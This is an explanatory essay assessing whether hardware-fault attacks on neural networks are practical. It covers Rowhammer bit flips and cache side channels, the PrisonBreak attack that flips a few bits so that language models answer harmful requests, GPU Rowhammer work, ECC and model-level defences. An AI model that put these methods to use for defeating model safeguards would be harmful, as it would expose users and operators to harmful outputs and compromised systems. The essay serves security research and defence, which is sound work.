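# Sanghyun Hong and the debate over whether hardware-fault attacks on neural networks are realistic

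## What Hong claims and what "practical" means

Sanghyun Hong is a computer scientist at Oregon State University who studies the security of machine learning, including hardware-fault attacks on neural networks. In these attacks, the attacker corrupts the numbers that make up the model while they are in a computer's memory, without changing the training data or the inputs. A related kind of attack copies a model's design by observing how the hardware behaves while the model runs, without changing anything. Hong has argued since his doctoral work that both are practical. Some researchers who study the underlying hardware flaw doubt that it matters much outside the laboratory, and part of the disagreement is about what "practical" means.

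### From Maryland to PrisonBreak

Hong received his first degree from Seoul National University in 2015. He writes on his homepage from his student years that by then he had led research projects with LG Electronics during his military service and founded a start-up. He then did his doctorate at the University of Maryland, College Park, under Tudor Dumitraș. Two of his early papers there were on the security of cloud infrastructure, the setting he later used for his attacks.

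The hardware work began with an October 2018 preprint, *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, which showed how to recognise a network's design from traces it leaves in a processor's cache. In *Terminal Brain Damage*, Hong, Frigo and colleagues (2019) reported that one flipped bit can ruin an image classifier. Hong, Dumitraș and three co-authors used cache traces again in *How to 0wn NAS in Your Spare Time* (2020), reconstructing two custom designs without error. The University of Maryland's project page for the three papers, *Practical Hardware Attacks on Deep Learning*, opens with the question of whether deep learning is robust to hardware attacks and gives the answer "No."

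Hong finished his doctorate in 2021 and became an assistant professor at Oregon State University, whose staff profile describes him as an "AI-hacker". Most of his later work is on subjects other than hardware, including poisoned training data and privacy. He returned to hardware in December 2024 with *PrisonBreak*, which extends the idea to large language models. Flipping at most 25 bits makes a model stop refusing harmful requests. The third version, from October 2025, includes an attack on a real graphics processor (GPU). In April 2025, he also co-wrote a paper on defence, about training networks to withstand corrupted parameters.

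### How the attacks work

A neural network is a series of layers, each doing simple arithmetic on the output of the one before. Its behavior depends on its parameters, the numbers set during training. To run a model, an operator loads the parameters into main memory and leaves them there unchanged while the model handles requests. If a parameter is corrupted in memory, it stays wrong for every later request until someone reloads the model.

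The classifiers in Hong's early work stored each parameter as a 32-bit floating-point number, which is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign *s*, eight hold the exponent *e*, and 23 hold the mantissa *m*, the digits after the leading 1. For ordinary values the number is

(−1)^s × 1.m × 2^(e − 127).

Some bits affect a parameter's value far more than others. Hong and colleagues give the example of 0.15625, which is 1.25 × 2^−3. Flipping one of the mantissa bits changes the value in the sixth decimal place. Flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 raises *e* by 128, so the parameter becomes 1.25 × 2^125, a number 38 digits long. When later layers add up their inputs, a term of that size can outweigh all the others.

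Rowhammer is a way to cause such flips from software. Main memory (DRAM) stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor, and the capacitors are arranged in rows. Reading a row activates it electrically, which slightly disturbs neighbouring rows. Charge also leaks on its own, so the memory refreshes every row at intervals. If a program activates the same rows often enough between refreshes, a cell in a neighbouring row can lose its value. Operating systems stop one program from writing to another's memory, but they don't prevent this attack because the attacker accesses only its own rows, and the electrical disturbance changes bits in the victim's. The attack needs no special privileges, but it requires susceptible memory and co-location, meaning that the attacker's program and the victim's model run on the same physical machine or chip.

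A side channel is information that leaks through a computation's physical or timing behaviour. Hong's example is the processor cache, a small, fast store that programs on one machine share. With Flush+Reload, a known technique, an attacker clears a piece of shared library code from the cache and later times how long it takes to reload. A quick load means the victim used that code in the meantime. Repeating this many times shows which functions the victim's model called and how long each took. Hong's methods use this trace to work out the model's architecture (the kinds, sizes and order of its layers), but they do not recover its parameters.

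The danger of a bit flip depends on the attacker, and Hong and colleagues classify attackers by their control over the flip and their knowledge of the victim's model. A surgical attacker can flip a chosen bit, while a blind one cannot tell where a flip will land. A white-box attacker knows at least part of the model, while a black-box attacker knows nothing about it. A surgical attacker with white-box knowledge can choose how much damage to do, from minor to catastrophic, or make the model misclassify one particular input while leaving the rest of its behaviour nearly intact. Without this knowledge, a surgical attacker can only hope for a drop in accuracy. Knowledge makes little difference to a blind attacker, who cannot act on it.

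### Hong's case for calling them practical

Hong (2021) stated his position most briefly in *A Sound Mind in a Vulnerable Body*, a February talk at the USENIX Enigma security conference. He said that most research on attacking machine learning attends to the "soundness of mind", treating a model as a piece of mathematics to which an adversary can feed bad training data or misleading inputs. He wanted the field to look at the model as a program running on hardware, a potentially "vulnerable body". He claimed that bit flips can wreck a model's accuracy, even when the attacker flips bits at random, and that an ordinary cache attacker can steal a design that was expensive to develop. A month later he made much the same argument to hardware-security specialists in a webinar, *Practical Hardware Attacks on Deep Learning* (2021).

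Hong (2021), in *Building Secure and Reliable Deep Learning Systems from a Systems Security Perspective*, blames the oversight on a division of labour. Machine-learning researchers had found that networks tolerate a lot of damage. In one earlier experiment, random errors in 2,600 of a model's 2.5 million parameters reduced its accuracy by no more than 5%. Systems-security researchers thought random memory errors were of little use to an attacker. Together, these views produced what Hong calls "a false sense of security". The experiments behind them were sound enough, but they measured the average effect of errors rather than the worst case, which is what an attacker looks for.

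His hypothesis goes further than "computers have flaws, and models run on computers". He holds that neural networks have computational properties, absent from traditional software, that make them "particularly vulnerable" to attacks already known. One is the sheer number of parameters. An attacker who uses Rowhammer against an operating system usually has to hit one specific bit, such as a bit that controls access to a page of memory, whereas a model offers targets almost everywhere. Another is regularity. A network works through its layers in sequence, and the time each layer takes depends on its dimensions, so a timing trace maps fairly directly onto a design. The same trace from a conventional program, with its many possible branches, would be far harder to interpret. (The dissertation's third project, on inputs that slow a model down, involves no hardware flaw.)

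Hong is most blunt in his blog post *Achilles Bits in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), where he asks whether Rowhammer is a practical threat and answers "Yup." He defines an Achilles bit as one whose flip reduces the model's accuracy by more than 10%. Earlier researchers had shown that an attacker can rent a virtual machine on the victim's host and flip bits in the victim's memory; Hong cites two papers from 2016, neither about neural networks. His own team then showed that a model contains many Achilles bits. He concludes that even the blind attacker is "a practical threat against DNNs [deep neural networks] running in the cloud."

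The second part depends on repeated flips. For VGG16, a widely used image classifier, Hong puts the chance that one random flip hits an Achilles bit at 1.32%. If flips land independently on random bits of the model, about 52 of them give an even chance of at least one hit. This is the basis for his claim that many blind flips turn the weakest attacker into "the strongest", but the claim is overstated. Repetition improves only the chance of a large drop in accuracy, and the blind attacker still cannot choose the kind of damage or target a particular input. The post also says that 62% of individual flip attempts hit an Achilles bit, but in the paper 62% is the share of runs that succeeded, and each run allowed up to 300 attempts.

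Hong also doesn't expect the people who run the hardware to solve the problem. In the post he gives three reasons: system-level defences often need special hardware, cloud providers would have to change their whole infrastructure to adopt them, and an attacker who could no longer use Rowhammer could look for another way to cause faults. He prefers defences built into the model. By the end of the dissertation he wants both kinds, designed together, and he lists GPUs, one of which *PrisonBreak* later attacked, among the newer hardware whose weaknesses nobody had yet mapped.

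### Four meanings of "practical"

In this literature, "practical" can mean at least four things: that someone has shown the attack in simulation, with measured or assumed hardware behaviour replacing some of the steps; that someone has carried out the whole attack on real hardware; that the attack is possible against systems deployed with their usual settings and defences; or that real attackers are using it.

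*Terminal Brain Damage* meets the first standard but not the second. Hong and colleagues simulated the flips, using a database of weak spots in 12 kinds of memory chip. They had first built all the steps on a physical machine, but dropped end-to-end tests because results from their own chips would have been hard to generalise. That choice was reasonable, because simulating 12 kinds of chip shows more about how much the danger varies than one successful break-in would, though only a break-in proves that the steps fit together. So in 2019 "a blind attacker can cripple an image classifier with Rowhammer" was true as a simulation result, but nobody could yet cite the paper as evidence that the attack had been carried out.

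*PrisonBreak* provides the second kind of evidence. Its attack overcame the refusals of five language models on an NVIDIA A6000, a workstation GPU. It assumed that the attacker takes turns with the victim on the same GPU and knows the model's parameters. The GPU also had to move idle data to the main computer when its own memory filled up. Error-correcting code (ECC), which uses extra stored bits to detect or repair small memory errors, had to be off. One successful attack does not show how many deployed systems meet these conditions.

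For Rowhammer in general, the prevalence study *FlippyRAM*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2026, found that fully automated attacks worked on 12.5% of the systems tested. That was fewer than laboratory work had suggested, but *FlippyRAM* calls it "enough to be a practical vector for threat actors". *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks*, a review of 32 papers that present such attacks, reports no known case of anyone using Rowhammer to attack outside academia. The two findings are compatible because *FlippyRAM* is about what attackers could do to machines in use, while the review is about what they are known to have done. Some attacks may have gone unnoticed, but the lack of known cases is still evidence about what attackers find worth the effort.

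When Hong calls the blind attacker a practical threat to models in the cloud, he is making a claim of the third kind, about ordinary deployments. He makes no claim of the fourth kind in his texts. In 2020 he supported the cloud claim with other people's end-to-end attacks on other software and his own simulation on neural networks. Most of the argument is about whether that evidence supports the claim.

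### The argument in three premises

Hong does not number his steps, but his case about bit flips needs all of these:

1. A few flipped bits do serious damage to a neural network.
2. Attackers can flip those bits in real memory.
3. Attackers can get close enough to the model, and know enough about it, to do so.

If all three hold, hardware faults are a practical danger to neural networks in ordinary use, and operators should defend against them.

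The main objection to the first premise is that the damage depends on how the model stores its numbers. Quantization stores parameters in fewer bits, often as 8-bit integers, which removes the exponent, where a flipped bit can change a value drastically. When Hong and colleagues quantized a small digit-recognition network, they found no vulnerable parameters.

Critics of the second say laboratory studies make Rowhammer look easier than it is. *Epistemology of Rowhammer Attacks* lists small samples and overestimated attacker capabilities among the threats to such research, but does not single out Hong. On the other side, Google's *Supporting Rowhammer research to protect the DRAM ecosystem* says current defences make attacks more difficult "but not impossible".

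One objection to the third premise is that the operator largely controls whether it holds. A company can deny an attacker both knowledge and access by keeping its parameters secret and not sharing its machines. Hong's cache attacks only partly answer this objection, because they recover a model's architecture but not its parameters, which a white-box bit-flip attack also uses. An attacker who only wants to steal the design can use the cache attacks even if the first two premises are false.

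The premises of the bit-flip attacks also have to hold for the same system at the same time. A fragile model is safe from Rowhammer if its memory isn't vulnerable to it or if no attacker can reach that memory.

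## How much damage a few flipped bits can do

In 2019, most machine-learning researchers would have doubted the first premise, based on both the experiment with 2,600 corrupted parameters and common practice. Engineers pruned networks, deleting many of the parameters to make a model smaller and faster, and some researchers deliberately added random noise to the parameters to protect against misleading inputs.

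But pruning a network removes the parameters that matter least, which is the best case for the model. Hong and colleagues wanted to know how much damage an attacker could do by flipping a single bit.

### Flipping every bit in turn

They looked for the worst case by brute force. They took 19 image classifiers for three standard collections of pictures: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). They flipped bits one at a time and measured the relative accuracy drop, or RAD, after each flip:

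RAD = (pristine accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / pristine accuracy.

A model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% has a relative accuracy drop (RAD) of 10%. The team counted a parameter as vulnerable if flipping just one of its 32 bits could produce a RAD above 10%.

Hong and colleagues tested every bit in the eight digit-recognition models. The largest ImageNet model, VGG16, has 138 million parameters, and testing every bit would have taken about 942 days, so they limited the tests on bigger models. They measured accuracy on a tenth of the test images. They flipped only exponent bits on CIFAR10, and only the top exponent bit of 20,000 randomly chosen parameters per model on ImageNet. The ImageNet counts are therefore more likely to be too low than too high.

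In 18 of the 19 models, between 40% and 51% of the parameters were vulnerable. The paper also reports single flips that reduced a model's accuracy by more than 90%, in "most" models according to its abstract and in all 19 according to its introduction.

The damage comes from the jump that turned 0.15625 into 1.25 × 2^125. The top exponent bit is 0 in every number with magnitude below 2, which includes nearly all trained parameters, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the parameter by 2^128. The next few exponent bits are usually 1 already, so flipping one of them only shrinks the parameter towards zero. When the team sorted the damaging flips in five of the models by direction, every one was from 0 to 1.

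About half the parameters are not vulnerable, because of their sign. Most of these networks use an activation function called ReLU, which replaces any negative result with zero before passing it to the next layer. A hugely negative parameter mostly produces negative results, so ReLU removes most of its effect. The nineteenth model used a variant, PReLU, that lets negative values through, and 99% of its parameters were vulnerable. Making the layers wider did not change the proportion of vulnerable parameters, and two common training techniques that keep parameters small hardly lowered it.

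Half the parameters are vulnerable, but that figure makes the danger look greater than it is, because a vulnerable parameter usually has only one dangerous bit. In the smallest digit model, 11,019 of about 699,000 possible bit flips were damaging, or 1.6%. The 10% threshold also groups moderate losses with those that ruin the model.

Even so, 1.6% is hard to reconcile with the earlier experiment on random errors. Hong and colleagues tested a CIFAR10 model of the same size, 2.5 million parameters, and found 47% of the parameters vulnerable. If each of those had one dangerous bit, 2,600 random flips would hit about 38 dangerous bits, and the model could hardly have kept its accuracy. The earlier researchers presumably used milder errors or another number format. If so, the difference between average and worst case explains less of the disagreement than Hong suggests, because a few dozen random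 flips are already dangerous in 32-bit floating point.

### Whether 8-bit storage removes the problem

All of this depends on the exponent, which an 8-bit integer doesn't have. Flipping the integer's highest bit moves it by 128 steps on a scale of 256. That is a large error for one parameter, but it can't outweigh the rest of the layer. Hong and colleagues found 30,686 vulnerable parameters in the digit reader before quantization and none after. Quantizing it lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points.

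Their one reservation was that training a large model from scratch in this form could take a week on a supercomputing cluster. Within the year, Rakin, He and Fan (2019) avoided this problem in *Bit-Flip Attack* by converting ready-trained ImageNet models to 8 bits without retraining, which lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 0.4 points.

But Rakin and colleagues had quantized the models to attack them. They assumed a white-box attacker who has the parameters and a small batch of images, but not the training data, and who can choose several bits to flip. Their search picked one flip at a time, each time choosing the one that would raise the model's error most. For ResNet-18, a standard classifier, 13 flips among 93 million bits reduced accuracy from about 70% to 0.1%, the same as guessing among a thousand classes. The larger ResNet-50 needed 11 flips. When they flipped 100 random bits in the same 8-bit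 ResNet-18, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

Storing the parameters in 4 or 6 bits made no consistent difference to the number of flips required, and neither did training a network on copies of itself with a bit already flipped. Rakin and colleagues attributed this to the number of targets, since a network may learn to withstand a few particular flips but will have others among its 93 million bits.

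So quantization protects well against random flips but poorly against chosen ones. Hong's boldest claim, that even a blind attacker is a practical threat, therefore depends on the model using floating-point numbers, unlike his claim about the surgical attacker with white-box knowledge.

Chosen bit flips can damage floating-point models, too, without changing the exponent. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) presents an attack called Deep Neural Lesion that flips only sign bits. Two sign flips cut ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet by 99.8%. Hong and colleagues had considered sign flips harmless, since changing the sign of a typical parameter moves it by at most two. Their 2019 analysis could not have revealed this damage, because on ImageNet it covered only the top exponent bit.

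The attacker in this work needs no images and never has to run the model, but must be able to read and change the stored parameters. Galil and colleagues list malicious software with full system privileges as one way to do so. Someone with that much control could delete the model, so the result matters more for attackers who can flip only a handful of bits, as with Rowhammer. The damage again depends on which bits are flipped. In many of the 48 ImageNet models Galil and colleagues tested, flipping as many as 100,000 random sign bits did not consistently reduce accuracy.

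### Language models that break and language models that obey

Large language models have far more parameters than these classifiers but are still vulnerable to chosen flips. Galil and colleagues took Qwen3-30B, a reasoning model that sends each piece of text through only a few of its many sub-networks, and reduced its accuracy from 78% to 0% with two sign flips.

The attack in *PrisonBreak* aims to make a model answer harmful requests while otherwise working normally, because an operator would soon notice and reload a model that gets everything wrong. The team tested ten open models from five families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 159 harmful prompts from a standard benchmark and used an automatic classifier to judge the answers. The models gave harmful answers to 9% of the prompts on average before the attack, and to 80–98%, depending on the model, after 5 to 25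 bit flips. Average accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 2.3 points, with the largest loss, 5.6 points, in school mathematics.

For comparison, a well-known attack that adds a specially built string of text to the prompt succeeded 52% of the time on the same models, and a method that edits billions of parameters reached 80%. Larger models were no harder to subvert than smaller ones, but training mattered somewhat. The Vicuna models, which had learned to refuse only by imitating example answers, took 5 to 20 flips to subvert. The others, most of which had also been trained on human preferences, took 13 to 25.

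The classifier sometimes counts repetitive nonsense as harmful. The team noticed this mainly in the output of a cruder attack they used for comparison. More importantly, these figures are for an attacker who knows the model's parameters and can flip any bit.

The models also stored their parameters in floating point. When the team repeated the attack on an 8-bit version of one Vicuna model, it succeeded on only 36.5% of prompts, compared with about 90% for the floating-point versions. Without any attack, the figure was 12%. The team suggests that more flips might raise the success rate. Quantization seems to be a bigger obstacle here than it was for Rakin and colleagues, perhaps because ruining a model's overall performance is easier than changing one behavior without affecting the others.

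Some of the best evidence that language models tolerate random flips, however, comes from Hong's own collaborations. In *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025) injected more than 13 million faults into models as they ran. For memory faults, they flipped two random bits of one parameter, assuming that error correction would repair a single flip. Across all tasks and fault types, performance fell by 2.28% on average. The largest fall was 13.09%, for a model solving school mathematics problems with a memory fault. Versions of that model quantized to 4 and 8 bits kept nearly 100% of their performance on the four multiple-choice tests they were given.

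Sun and colleagues conclude that language models "are not truly resilient to random bit-flips", because the averages hide some badly garbled or subtly wrong answers. This is a fair warning to operators about reliability, but weak evidence that a blind attacker could do much damage. Two random bits out of sixteen include the top exponent bit one time in eight, so even the worst figure is roughly what one would expect if that bit caused most of the harm and the others very little.

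Averages can also hide security failures. In *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, a study from Hong's group, Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of two-bit fault to agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by using software tools in a loop. One test was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. Random faults barely changed the average success rate of these attacks, which went from 32.7% to 32.5% for their main model. But when they reran the whole test with a single fault that had led to a successful injection, the rate rose from 31% to 43% overall, and from 57% to 92% in tasks set in the messaging program Slack. The agent still did its ordinary work as well as before.

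As Hong argued in 2019 in a different setting, faults are harmless on average, but there are harmful exceptions. The team picked the harmful fault here because it had already caused a failure, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are. Rubey and colleagues call for more rigorous statistics to separate the effect of faults from the ordinary variation between runs. With two of the three models, agents recovered from about a quarter of the malformed tool calls and finished the task correctly.

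### Defences built into the model

The first premise would be much weaker if the defences Hong prefers, those built into the model, worked reliably with little loss of accuracy. Besides quantization, Hong and colleagues tried capping the activations, the values that each layer passes to the next, to limit the effect of any one enormous parameter. With a fixed cap of 6, the share of vulnerable parameters in AlexNet, an older ImageNet classifier, fell from 47% to 3%, but its accuracy fell from 57% to 40%. VGG16 lost even more accuracy, and 12% of its parameters remained vulnerable.

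They then set each layer's cap at the largest value they had seen there in normal use. Accuracy returned to its original level in both models, and 5% of parameters in AlexNet and 12% in VGG16 remained vulnerable. The paper presents this as a trade-off, but its figures make it look favourable, since the caps kept most of the protection without retraining or any measured loss of accuracy. They would be a poor defence against an attacker who can choose among the parameters that remain vulnerable.

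Capping activations also fails to protect language models. *PrisonBreak* tested Ranger, a defence of this type, on three models, and the attack succeeded as often as without it. The paper suggests that language models produce very large activations in normal use, so the caps are too loose to catch anything.

Clipping the parameters worked much better at first. Before each answer, this defence forces every parameter back into its layer's original range. Average attack success fell from 87.2% to 9.6%, about the level of unattacked models. But when the team let the attacker choose only flips that kept parameters within that range, success rose to 70.2%. Telling the model to consider the user's intention before answering also held success to 7.8% at first, but it reached 88.7% when the attacker searched for flips that worked with those instructions in place.

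These recoveries require the attacker to know which defence the operator uses. Clipping should also reduce the damage from most random flips in floating-point models, because the dangerous ones push a parameter far outside its range, but the team did not test this.

Pranto, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions*, the paper on defence from Hong's group, try to train the fragility out. Training adjusts the parameters to make the loss, a measure of the model's error, as low as possible. If the loss curves upwards steeply around the final values, a small change in a parameter does a lot of harm, and if the surface is flat it does little. The Hessian *H* is the matrix of second derivatives that describes this curvature, and its trace, Tr(*H*), adds the curvature up over all directions. Pranto and colleagues add it to the loss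 as a penalty:

total loss = *L* + α Tr(*H*),

where α sets the weight of the penalty. Computing *H* in full would take far too long, so they estimate the trace by averaging *v*ᵀ*Hv* over vectors *v* whose entries are randomly +1 or −1. They use only the largest curvature values, and apply the penalty only when the curvature rises above an earlier level.

There is a theoretical reason to doubt that this would work, since curvature describes the effect of small changes and multiplying a parameter by 2^128 is a large one. Pranto and colleagues raise the problem themselves, and three existing methods for finding flatter surfaces had almost no effect in their tests. Their own method reduced the share of vulnerable parameters by 6.5 to 12 percentage points across five image models, but more than a third of the parameters in most of them remained vulnerable. Hong and colleagues got a much larger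 improvement from capping activations, although the two teams mostly tested different models.

The method did better against chosen flips. Using the attack from Rakin and colleagues, an attacker needed 31 flips instead of 13 to ruin a ResNet-18, and 29 instead of 11 for a ResNet-50. However, the method slowed training by a factor of about ten for the CIFAR10 models. For large models, the team reduced this factor to 1.18 by applying the penalty only to the last few layers, which they believed were the most fragile based on Hong's earlier work. Rakin and colleagues found the opposite in a VGG16, where 20 flips in the first layer destroyed the network but 20 in the last layer left it at 85% accuracy.

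How much protection the extra flips add depends on how many an attacker can cause. Pranto and colleagues say that Rowhammer usually produces fewer than 10 to 20 flips in well-protected memory. If so, an attacker could cause the 11 flips needed against an ordinary ResNet-50 but not the 29 needed against the hardened one.

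## Whether attackers can flip the right bits in real memory

An attacker using Rowhammer can flip only some bits, because some cells in a memory chip are weaker than others and a weak cell usually flips in only one direction. The second premise therefore depends on whether a given machine has enough weak cells and whether an attacker can get the right part of a model stored in them.

### Hong's simulated attacks

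Hong and colleagues simulated two attacks, one surgical and one blind, using 12 memory setups. In each setup, between 1,365 and 21,538 cells flipped from 0 to 1, the damaging direction.

The surgical attacker first hammers its own memory to find a weak cell in a useful position, then gets the system to place part of the victim's model there. One way is deduplication, which saves memory by keeping a single copy of identical pages (4,096-byte blocks) from different programs. Hong and colleagues counted the rows an attacker would have to hammer to find a suitable cell. The minimum was 4, the median 64 and the maximum 4,679. These figures were the same for all five ImageNet models. A page holds only 1,024 parameters, and each model has so many vulnerable ones that nearly any cell that can flip a top exponent bit is suitable.

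They assumed that hammering a row takes 0.2 seconds. The search would then take less than a second at best, 13 seconds in the median case and almost 16 minutes at worst. The worst case is well over the "few minutes" in their summary. These times cover only the search. They assumed that the attacker could then move the model onto the weak cell, and on that basis gave the attacker a success rate of 100%.

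For the blind attacker, they simulated 25 runs against VGG16 on each memory setup. Each run allowed up to 300 hammering attempts, which would take one minute at 0.2 seconds each. On average, 15.6 of the 25 runs reduced the model's accuracy by more than 10%. The attack succeeded in 24 runs on the most vulnerable memory and in one on the least vulnerable, where a single flipped bit removed 99.9% of the model's accuracy.

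Only 6 of the 300 runs (2%) crashed the victim's program. This low rate matters because crashes alert the operator. In his 2020 post, Hong reports a crash rate of 0.08%, dividing the six crashes by 7,500 attempts. But 7,500 is the maximum number of attempts for one memory setup (25 runs of up to 300 attempts each), while the six crashes were counted across all 12 setups.

Two of the simulation's assumptions favour the attacker more than this arithmetic does. First, the simulated flips could land only in the victim program's memory, so the crash count leaves out any damage to the operating system or other programs. Hong and colleagues argue that even an attacker who knows little about how the system allocates memory can influence where data ends up. That may be true, but an attacker with that influence is not entirely blind. Second, the simulation began with memory known to be vulnerable,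 whereas fully automated attacks failed on most of the systems in the *FlippyRAM* study.

### Objections and tests on real machines

In *Attacking Deep Learning AI Hardware with Universal Adversarial Perturbation*, Sadi, Talukder and colleagues (2021) argue that bit-flip attacks are "hard to implement in real-time" because they require a fair amount of knowledge about a model's architecture and parameters. This objection doesn't apply to a blind attacker, who needs no such knowledge. They propose instead adding a fixed pattern of noise to every image inside the hardware that runs the model. Their attack works without any knowledge of the model, but it needs malware with administrator privileges, and they tested it in simulation too. Rowhammer doesn't need those privileges, so it isn't obvious that their attack is easier.

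Tol, Islam and colleagues (2023) object in *Don't Knock!* that simulated attacks often let the attacker flip any combination of bits, while weak cells in real memory are rare and scattered, and an attacker can typically flip only about one bit per page. An attack that needs two particular bits in the same page will usually fail. This is a problem for attacks like the one by Rakin and colleagues, who chose 13 bits without considering which cells in memory could be flipped. The limit hardly affects the surgical attack that Hong and colleagues simulated, because that attack needs only one flip and can use almost any vulnerable parameter.

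Researchers have since shown that an attack can work within this limit. In *DeepHammer* (2020), Yao, Rakin and Fan searched only for bits that the machine's memory could flip, then carried out the whole attack on real computers. They reduced quantized image classifiers to random guessing within minutes. Tol and colleagues also worked within the limit when they attacked a small classifier running on real hardware. By flipping 10 of its 2.2 million bits, they planted a backdoor, which makes a model misclassify images that contain a particular pattern. The pattern worked 92% of the time, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed above 89%.

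A year after Hong's simulation, there was direct evidence that a surgical attacker with white-box knowledge could ruin a model in real memory, even if the model was stored as 8-bit integers. These tests don't support his claim about the blind attacker, since both teams carefully chose which bits to flip. The *DeepHammer* machines also used DDR3, an older type of memory without the defences that manufacturers later built into their chips.

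### Refresh defences and error correction

The main defence of this kind is target row refresh, introduced with DDR4, the next generation of memory. The chip detects rows that a program activates unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows. Attackers get around it by also accessing many decoy rows, so that the chip fails to detect the rows used in the attack.

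ECC handles bit flips after they happen. The usual kind can correct one wrong bit in a small block of data or detect two. Three wrong bits can look the same as a single error, which leads ECC to change a bit that was correct. ECC is therefore a strong defence when flips are rare, but it weakens when they are dense enough for several to fall in the same block. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier attacks that defeated forms of ECC in the main memory of ordinary computers, from DDR3 to DDR5.

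### From main memory to GPUs

The attack in *PrisonBreak* requires flipping up to 25 chosen bits, so its success depends heavily on the memory. The evidence changed over the paper's three versions. The first, from December 2024, concludes that the attack "reliably jailbreaks all evaluated models" on the kinds of system that earlier bit-flip attacks had targeted. The second calls the danger "a pressing, practical threat" and makes clear that its end-to-end evaluation was a simulation based on profiles of 56 memory modules. On more than 20 of them, especially low-power modules, the simulated attack succeeded over 99% of the time. The team preferred simulating many modules to "a one-off attack on a specific hardware instance", much as Hong and his earlier co-authors had in 2019. They carried out the attack on a real GPU only for the third version, after they had already called the threat practical.

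Large language models usually run on GPUs, which have their own memory, so simulations of main memory were only indirect evidence. In 2025, researchers at the University of Toronto were the first to use Rowhammer against a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. Their attack, GPUHammer, flipped an average of two bits in each of the four memory banks (large blocks of rows within a chip) they tested. They used these flips to reduce the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers.

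NVIDIA responded with a notice on 9 July 2025. In it, NVIDIA pointed out that the researchers' A6000 did not have system-level ECC turned on, according to *Nvidia warns its GPUs* (2025), a mailing from the Israeli academic computing centre IUCC. TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* reported that NVIDIA advised customers to turn on system-level ECC.

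The *PrisonBreak* team then built on the Toronto group's techniques to test an A6000 with ECC off. They hammered eight banks and found ten weak cells, at least a thousand times fewer than other researchers had found in main memory. The attack needed 19 to 25 flips, depending on the model, but used only two of the ten cells. The team could reuse them because a different part of the model can land on the same cells each time the GPU moves the idle model out to the main computer and back.

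The five models then gave harmful answers to 69–91% of the test prompts, compared with 80–98% when the team could choose any bit. Accuracy on ordinary tasks fell by 3.3 points on average, one point more than without the hardware limits. Every flip the team attempted worked. This is the best evidence for Hong's second premise, because it shows that an attacker can make about 20 precise changes to a large model even when the memory has hardly any weak cells.

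But the team may have been lucky with its card. Both of the useful cells flip the top exponent bit of a 16-bit parameter from 0 to 1. If weak cells were spread evenly over the 16 bit positions and the two directions, a card with ten of them would have at least one of this kind only about a quarter of the time. The search might have found another way to use the remaining cells, but the team didn't test this.

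### Attacks that work with ECC on

Three attacks from 2026, GDDRHammer, GeForge and GPUBreach, produced more bit flips on the A6000 than GPUHammer had, and used them to take over the computer instead of damaging a model. They corrupt the GPU's page tables, which determine what memory each program may use. With one altered entry, an ordinary program can read and write other programs' memory and then gain full control of the machine. An attacker with that control can overwrite a model's parameters directly, so the model's ability to withstand bit flips no longer protects it.

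The IOMMU limits which parts of the computer's main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only with the IOMMU off, while GPUBreach worked even with it on. Lin and colleagues write that ECC was enough to stop all three attacks.

Lin and colleagues' own attack, GPUThor, was harder to stop. Earlier GPU attacks had hammered the decoy rows about as hard as the rows next to the victim's data. Lin and colleagues concentrated on the rows next to the data, and found that the refresh defence on these cards acts much less often than earlier researchers had assumed. With ECC off, they caused 72,000 to 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards. On the A6000 they caused about 114,000 per gigabyte, compared with 758 for GDDRHammer and 16 for GPUHammer. That is more than 14,000 flips per bank, whereas *PrisonBreak* reported ten flips across eight banks on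 the same model of card.

ECC would still repair nearly all of these flips, because they fall in separate blocks. By the paper's averages, the team caused roughly 189,000 flips on the four cards. Only 387 pairs and two triples shared a 16-byte block, the size NVIDIA's ECC appears to use. But an attacker can keep hammering until a pair turns up. With ECC on, Lin and colleagues caused 94 errors in four banks of an A6000 that the code could detect but not repair, or about one an hour. Each one stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the card. They also caused one triple error, which the code repaired wrongly without reporting a problem.

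Both detected and undetected errors let an attacker take over the host computer. After a detected error, programs on the GPU can keep using the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds, which was long enough to gain full control if the IOMMU was off. The undetected error worked even with the IOMMU on. The attack took about four days to prepare and less than two minutes to carry out.

Lin and colleagues tested ECC only on the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that gave them no way to turn it on. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) incorrectly reports that the takeover worked on all four cards with ECC on.

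Lin and colleagues also did not try to make targeted changes to a model protected by ECC, which would be much harder than the attack in *PrisonBreak*. ECC corrects a single flip in a block, and two flips stop the GPU and the model running on it. To change a parameter unnoticed, the attacker needs three flips in the same block, and ECC's faulty repair then flips a fourth bit that the attacker did not choose. Lin and colleagues found one such triple in four banks, so making 20 precise changes this way looks out of reach for now. An attack through the page tables is more plausible, since the undetected error gave them free access to the GPU's memory, where a model's parameters would be. In their test, though, the attacker was the GPU's only user.

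### Data-centre memory and NVIDIA's advice

GPUThor's four cards all use GDDR6 memory and belong to one generation of NVIDIA hardware. Many of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs use high-bandwidth memory (HBM) instead, and nobody has yet reported a successful Rowhammer attack on one of those. The GPUHammer team found no bit flips on an A100, and Lin and colleagues found none on an A30, both of which use HBM. Lin and colleagues also found none on several newer GDDR6 cards or on the data-centre A10, L4 and L40.

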